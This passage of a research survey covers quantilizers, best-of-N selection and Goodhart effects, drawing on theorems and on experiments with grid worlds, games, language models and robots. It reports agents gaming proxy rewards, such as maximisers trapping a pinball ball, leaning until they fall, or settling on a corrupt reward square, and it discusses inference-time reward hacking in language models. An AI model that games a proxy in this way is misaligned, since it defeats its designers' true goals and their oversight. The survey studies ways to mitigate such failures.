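Kosoy attaches both the proxy reward and the hidden penalty to states. A base policy, which describes how a trusted person acts in each state, takes the place of γ. Let d_π(s) be the share of time that a policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let d_γ(s) be the same share for the base policy. If the average penalty under the base policy is at most k, the guaranteed value of π is

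E_π[U] − k · max_s d_π(s)/d_γ(s).

In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state whose visits the policy increases by the largest factor over the base policy, just as all the error fell on one action in Taylor's worst case. If the policy visits no state more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, the deduction is at most k/q, as before.

An agent can't reach a state without passing through others, so finding the best policy takes more than keeping the top-ranked states. Kosoy proved that a computer can still find it in *polynomial time*, which means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem's description. If the weight on later steps shrinks at a constant rate, the agent can follow the best policy by looking only at the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random.

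For the practice questions, the state could record the week and how many exam questions a student has seen. Seeing all five would then be a separate state with its own penalty. A limit of 10 on the ratio of visits would let at most one student in 10,000 reach that state.

Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, known transition probabilities, and an agent that always knows which state it is in. Kosoy also assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the states visited. Penalties are therefore added over states instead of actions, which helps only if the state records whatever makes a combination of actions harmful. In the trading example, the state would have to include the contents of the file. There are 2^1,000,000 possible files, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states would never finish.

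*Correlated Proxies* supports limiting visits to states in practice. Its theorem uses the χ² divergence between two policies' visits to states, and the paper also proves that almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, for example, a policy can stay close to the base policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, but still leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

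The best penalty on changes in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy there, and both gave a true reward of about −73,000. Penalising changes in how often the policy visited each combination of state and action raised the true reward to about −48,000, close to the −43,000 from training on the true reward. This second method needs an extra network to estimate how the visits differ, so it does not enforce an exact cap.

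Staying near a base policy can also block real improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead proposes screening the experiences an agent learns from. The agent forecasts how it would behave after training with and without a new experience, and scores both forecasts using its current estimate of value. It discards the experience if including it lowers the score. If the estimate is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience lowers true value by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. But this guarantee covers one experience at a time, so small losses could still add up over thousands of them.

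### Drawing once and staying put

Everitt and colleagues' quantilizer for corrupted rewards avoids repeated draws by picking one high-reward state and staying there. With 0.1% of states corrupt, its long-run average loss was at most about 0.06.

Drawing only once matters if a corrupt state does irreversible harm. At the theorem's threshold, at most 3.2% of the kept states are corrupt, so the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of settling in one. If it drew a new state 100 times, with a 3.2% chance of corruption each time, its average loss would be the same, but it would have a 96% chance of entering a corrupt state at least once.

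However, before it draws, the agent moves at random until it has visited every state, including the corrupt ones. The theorem assumes that no state is a trap, and nothing that happens during a finite period of exploration affects a long-run average. The result therefore offers no protection against a state that does lasting harm on the first visit.

Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizer on a grid of 25 squares. Four squares had a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, a standard learning agent averaged a true reward of 0.009 because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilizer, with a threshold of 0.8, averaged 0.77. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected when an unlucky draw lasts for the rest of the run. With only one good square, the same quantilizer averaged 0.05.

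Most tasks don't let an agent earn high rewards by standing still. For these, Everitt and colleagues define a general version that groups states into separate sets, each with a policy that collects reward from every state in its set. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy for that state's set. Policies that draw on many states are therefore more likely to be chosen, and a few corrupt states can do less damage to them. If m of the N states in these sets are corrupt, and each policy collects an average observed reward of at least δ from its set, then

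average loss ≤ 1 − δ(1 − m/N).

This bound is often weak. An agent that spends 80% of its time travelling between rewarding states can't have a δ above 0.2, so the bound is at least 0.8 even with no corruption. Everitt and colleagues also consider this version unsuitable for practical use because it requires estimating the value of every possible policy.

### Which Goodhart effects get worse

Making many decisions does little to worsen regressional Goodhart. If each prediction has a new, independent error, the average overestimate per decision stays the same and becomes easier to predict. An error that recurs in every decision doesn't cancel out, but the designers get more chances to notice it.

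Extremal Goodhart gets much worse over many decisions, because each one is another chance to draw a rare action from beyond a break in the relation between U and V. A series of ordinary actions can also lead to a situation that none of the people whose behavior γ is based on has ever been in, where both the proxy and a learned γ may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent with a lifetime KL limit can also use its whole allowance at once in such a situation.

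Causal Goodhart gets worse when earlier actions change what later ones do. In the exam example, each practice question slightly weakens the link between scores and learning, and the fifth breaks it. Wide deployment can have the same effect through many users at once. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption stays fixed, and leave open what happens if the agent's actions can change it.

Repeated decisions also help adversaries, who can watch what the system does and may need to succeed only once. A publisher with a 1% chance of capturing each of a quantilizer's choices has a 63% chance of capturing at least one of 100 choices. An opponent could even make the trading example plausible. With q = 0.5 and two equally likely actions, a quantilizer always makes the trade that ranks higher, so anyone who could influence that ranking every minute could choose the file's contents one bit at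 a time, without making any single trade more than twice as likely as under γ.

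## What have experiments found?

Few experiments have tested quantilizers directly. Two early ones found that a quantilizer can do much better on the goal V than a maximiser, but they give little evidence that it does better than a system that imitates people. Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments with best-of-N sampling, which is closely related to quantilization. In those experiments, some selection usually helps, and stronger selection often loses part of the gain.

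### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey collected demonstrations of three computer tasks and gave each task a proxy that differed from the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy U | True reward V | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Position to the right | Finishing quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
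| Hopper: move a simulated robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by U, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy them. Carey reported results for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five training runs for each, and compared them with those of a network trained to copy all the demonstrations and a reinforcement-learning agent trained to maximise the proxy.

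The quantilizers had a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract says that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", but the maximiser is the only baseline it outperformed on all three.

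Video Pinball was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Trapping the ball can only lower V below U, so no hidden gains can mask hidden losses. This should have made it the best case, but U did not clearly rise as q fell, so the trained networks were hardly selecting for the score. One likely reason is a shortage of data, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper.

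Carey names two errors that the theory leaves out. The system has samples from γ but not γ itself, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. The Hopper result has a further weakness, because at each step its networks performed the average of their predicted movements instead of sampling one. A rule that always makes the same choice in the same situation has no useful probability cap. The success in Hopper is therefore good evidence for copying the best 38 of 3,835 demonstrations, but it hardly tests the cap.

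Carey doesn't sort the tasks by Goodhart effect. Hopper fits extremal Goodhart best, because people who leaned further forward tended to do better, while the maximiser leaned until it fell. The other two tasks are closer to causal Goodhart, because in both the maximiser found a way to raise the score without doing what the score was supposed to reward.

### The grid with a corrupt square

The grid experiment by Everitt and colleagues can also be used to check theory against practice. One corrupt square shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, while the good squares are worth 0.9 each and empty squares give only 0.1. At thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 alike, the agent should therefore choose at random among the good squares and the corrupt one. This gives a predicted average V for each layout.

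| Good squares | Predicted V | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Softmax agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The results, averaged over 100 runs, were close to the prediction when there were two or four good squares. With one good square and a high threshold, the agent ended up on the corrupt square far more often than the predicted half of the time. Nothing in the agent's definition explains this, so the program probably didn't match the definition.

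The softmax agent also chooses its actions at random, with exponentially more probability on higher-valued ones. It still spent most of its time on the corrupt square, because it randomised over individual moves rather than over sources of reward.

Direct tests since 2019 are scarce. When Cohen and colleagues reviewed earlier work on quantilization in 2024, they cited only Taylor, Carey, and Everitt and colleagues. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* wrote that turning a language model into a quantilizer should not be hard, but expected the result to perform too poorly in practice.

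### Why best-of-N is informative

The same comment suggests approximating a quantilizer by drawing N samples from γ and picking at random from the top 1/N of them. Taken literally, this is best-of-N, because the top 1/N of N samples is a single sample.

Best-of-N satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. It can return an action a only if a is among the N draws from γ, which has probability at most N·γ(a). So no action is more than N times as likely as under γ, and the average hidden cost is at most N times that of imitation.

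A quantilizer has the highest average U that a given cap permits, so best-of-N can't beat it at the same cap. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 0.95, while best-of-10 averages 10/11, or about 0.91. Best-of-19 also averages 0.95, but its cap is 19 instead of 10.

Best-of-N is also exactly equivalent to a quantilizer whose q varies at random from one use to the next. Given the second-best sample's score, the best sample is a random draw from everything in γ that scores higher, which is what a quantilizer with its cut-off at that score would choose. The average q is 2/(N + 1), or 0.18 for N = 10.

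The average V of best-of-N is therefore a weighted average of what quantilizers with different values of q achieve, so at least one fixed q must do as well or better. Whenever best-of-N does better than imitation, some quantilizer does too, and the same is true of doing worse.

Best-of-N is popular partly because it takes little compute. To imitate a quantilizer with q = 0.1 more closely, a developer could draw 100 samples and pick at random from the ten best, though this takes ten times as many samples as best-of-10. This keeps the probability of choosing any action a to at most 10γ(a), because each of the 100 draws produces a with probability γ(a) and has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score of the pick is about 0.946.

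Several recent studies use a softer rule, *soft best-of-N*. It draws N samples and picks sample i with a probability proportional to

exp(λ·U(i)),

where λ sets how sharply the rule favours high scores. At λ = 0 it is imitation, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. It still picks one of N samples, so the cap of N applies at every λ.

Like quantilization, soft best-of-N spreads its choice over several good candidates, but it uses the size of the scores as well as their order, which matters when errors are enormous. In the earlier example, a bug adds at least 100 to the scores of 1% of lesson plans. A sample of 75 plans includes at least one of these 53% of the time, and soft best-of-75 with λ = 1 would then almost certainly pick one. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one only 10% of the time, because how far a plan's score exceeds the cut-off doesn't affect its chance of being picked.

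Results for selection may not hold for other ways of optimising a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares selection with training a model's weights and with revising its prompts, and treats the behaviours each method can reach as a central difference. It reports no new language-model experiments, but the difference is clear in principle, since selecting among N samples can only return answers the model already produces, while training doesn't have this limit.

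### When stronger selection starts to hurt

Researchers knew before 2025 that optimising a language model for a learned reward could first raise and then lower its true quality. According to Cohen and colleagues, a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that true reward followed a roughly quadratic curve, bending downwards, as optimisation increased.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied the same pattern for selection in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under best-of-N, as N grows, average V either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

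The theorem also requires that V itself change direction at most once along the proxy ranking, a condition its statement omits. Suppose an action that outranks a share u of γ has V = u³ − 1.92u² + 1.08u. As N rises, average V then changes direction twice, from 0.150 at N = 1 to 0.160 at N = 2, 0.151 at N = 10 and 0.158 at N = 100. A designer who raised N until average V first fell would stop at the right place here, but might stop too early in other cases.

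Their first experiment deliberately creates extremal Goodhart. They had a small language model write 60,000 answers to one prompt from a summarisation dataset, then scored the answers with a reward model. They set U equal to V for most answers, but made V fall as U rose among the highest-scoring ones. As N increased, average V under best-of-N rose at first and then fell.

Even when the disagreement covered only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N with the best λ averaged about 10% higher V than ordinary best-of-N, starting at around N = 50. The disagreement mattered so much because N was large. Best-of-50 returns an answer from the top 5% about 92% of the time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so 50% of the time.

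In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences as a stand-in for V. They trained much smaller reward models to predict its preferences, using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs they added 25% label noise to imitate disagreement between human raters. They applied each small model to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each.

In some runs V rose and then fell, and soft best-of-N with the right λ reached the peak without the later decline. In others, optimizing the proxy lowered V from the start, so the best choice was λ = 0, which is imitation. This experiment mixes two effects, because the label noise is a regressional problem but a small model trained on noisy labels also makes systematic errors. Independent noise with light tails would slow the rise in V without reversing it, so the declines suggest an extremal failure as well.

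Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm, HedgeTune, for choosing N or λ. It takes answers scored on both U and V and finds the setting at which more selection stops helping. They suggest that a more expensive reward model or a language model judge could supply the V scores. One could also use the same data to set q for a quantilizer, but the data must include enough top-ranked answers to show how they fail. The first experiment had 3,000 answers in the top 5%, while a trial of 200 answers would have about ten.

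They also introduce *best-of-Poisson*, which draws a random number of samples and picks the best. With evenly spread scores, its KL divergence from γ is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for its average U. Their formula for its distribution implies that its probability cap equals its average number of samples. When scores can't become extreme, a policy can therefore be almost optimal under a KL penalty and still obey a modest cap. The failure of KL penalties described earlier requires heavy-tailed scores.

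### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lowered the scores of unfamiliar answers, a method they call *caution*. This changes the proxy's ranking, whereas selecting less strongly leaves it as it is. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward.

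They tested it with a three-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). V was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
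| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Heavy selection on the reward alone lowered accuracy on every test, and on BigBench-Hard accuracy fell almost to zero. The exact relation between best-of-N and quantilizers implies that some fixed q would have reached at least the peak accuracy, which is the first figure in each row of the "reward alone" column. Caution did better than those peaks on all three tests.

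Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement on GSM8K, which matches the result of comparing caution's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both are measured at N = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, or about 13%. They also describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, but in their own figures it falls 1.5 points from its peak.

On the two harder tests, the best method ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar-looking answer. The familiarity network was trained only on GSM8K, so these tests were unfamiliar to it too. The values of N started at 1, where every method just imitates the language model, so imitation can't have scored much above 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. Choosing the most familiar-looking answer therefore beat both imitation and the reward model.

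In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the caution penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also moved a short, correct solution in the required format from 976th to first. Some of the benefit may come from recognising the expected format, since the wrong solution also did not follow the formatting instructions.

Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to answers outside the range the reward model learned from, so the experiment tests extremal Goodhart. They also compare caution with an earlier method that keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the base model's, as measured by χ². They report that the earlier method prevents the decline as N grows but seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N, because it holds back all unusual answers equally. A quantilizer has the same limitation.

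Predicting the features more accurately did not make caution work better. The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones, but accuracy at N = 512 was 78.4% to 80.2% with the larger networks and 81.3% to 82.2% with the smaller ones. If a network also predicts unusual answers well, its prediction error can't be used to identify them.

### Robots with a faulty simulator

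The robot study introduced earlier, by Khattar and colleagues, controlled the proxy's errors directly. At each decision, a robot-control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A simulator predicted each sequence's result and scored it half on safety and half on progress with the task. The simulated robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers ran 60 task cases ten times each.

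The scoring simulator had one of three deliberate faults. The first made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the second made it respond too strongly. Both are systematic errors. The third added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The next table compares ordinary best-of-75 with the best soft setting for each fault.

| Fault | Safe completion: best-of-75 | Soft | Episodes with a violation: best-of-75 | Soft |
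|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Random position noise | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Softer selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points under the systematic errors and by about one under random noise. The systematic errors most resemble extremal Goodhart, because the simulator uses the wrong model of the arm and selection favours the movements whose results this model overestimates most. The random noise is closest to regressional Goodhart, where softer selection helps less.

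These gains are modest, and part of them may be chance. With 600 episodes per setting, a difference of four points is only about one and a half standard errors if the runs were independent, and each gain is for the best of four values of λ. Part of the gain may also have nothing to do with simulator faults. Soft selection with a faulty simulator did slightly better than best-of-75 with a perfect one, which completed 49.8% of tasks safely, and even the perfect simulator looked only five control steps ahead.

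Averaged over the three faults, raising N from 1 to 75 in ordinary best-of-N increased safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. The clearest cases where a larger N made results worse were in particular groups of tasks, which the researchers picked out after seeing the results. For tasks near simulated human hands with an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. With 18 runs per case, the fall in safe completion was similar, from 77% to 64%.

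The researchers also counted movements that the simulator predicted to be safe but that broke a safety rule. As N went from 5 to 75, the number of these that the robot chose rose from 95 to 161 under random noise, from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. Filtering out movements that the simulator predicts to be unsafe can't remove these. A quantilizer that used the same simulator would miss them too, although a larger q would favour them less.

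These increases are much smaller than the fifteenfold rise in the cap. But each episode had up to 40 separate decisions, so at N = 75 the cap for a whole episode can reach about 10⁷⁵, which is so high that any reassurance has to come from the measured error rates.

Reweighting safety and progress to suit each fault helped in the tasks near human hands, but with the weak arm it lowered safe completion across the wider set of tasks from 54.2% to 48.8%. Under random noise, the fitted weight on safety was zero.

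The paper also cites two other robot studies from 2026. Bakshi and Bose found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences could reduce the true return by up to 76%, and that best-of-N could do worse than taking a single sampled action. Luo and colleagues trained robot policies against a learned visual critic and found more failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object.

### Causal effects, adversaries and rare harms

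None of these studies was designed to test causal Goodhart. The corrupt square and the trapped pinball come closest, but in both the fault was a fixed part of the environment. No experiment tested a quantilizer with a proxy learned from people who acted on hidden facts, as in the example of the doctor and the drug, or measured what happens when many users follow the same recommendation.

There is even less evidence on adversarial Goodhart. In every study, the scoring program and the source of samples stayed the same whatever the selection rule picked. Researchers could easily adapt the language-model experiments into a basic test by replacing a known share r of the samples with high-scoring bad answers and checking how often each rule picks one. In theory, with r = 1%, best-of-10 would pick a planted answer 9.6% of the time and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would pick one 10% of the time. A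 more realistic test would let the person planting the answers watch the results and adapt.

The experiments also involve failures that are common under γ, whereas the cap is most useful against rare ones. The robot broke a safety rule in 10.3% of episodes without selection, so a tenfold cap would allow a violation in every episode. On GSM8K, the language model got roughly a fifth or more of the answers wrong under imitation, so a fivefold cap would rule out almost nothing. To test protection against one-in-a-million disasters, researchers would probably have to plant them at a known rate.
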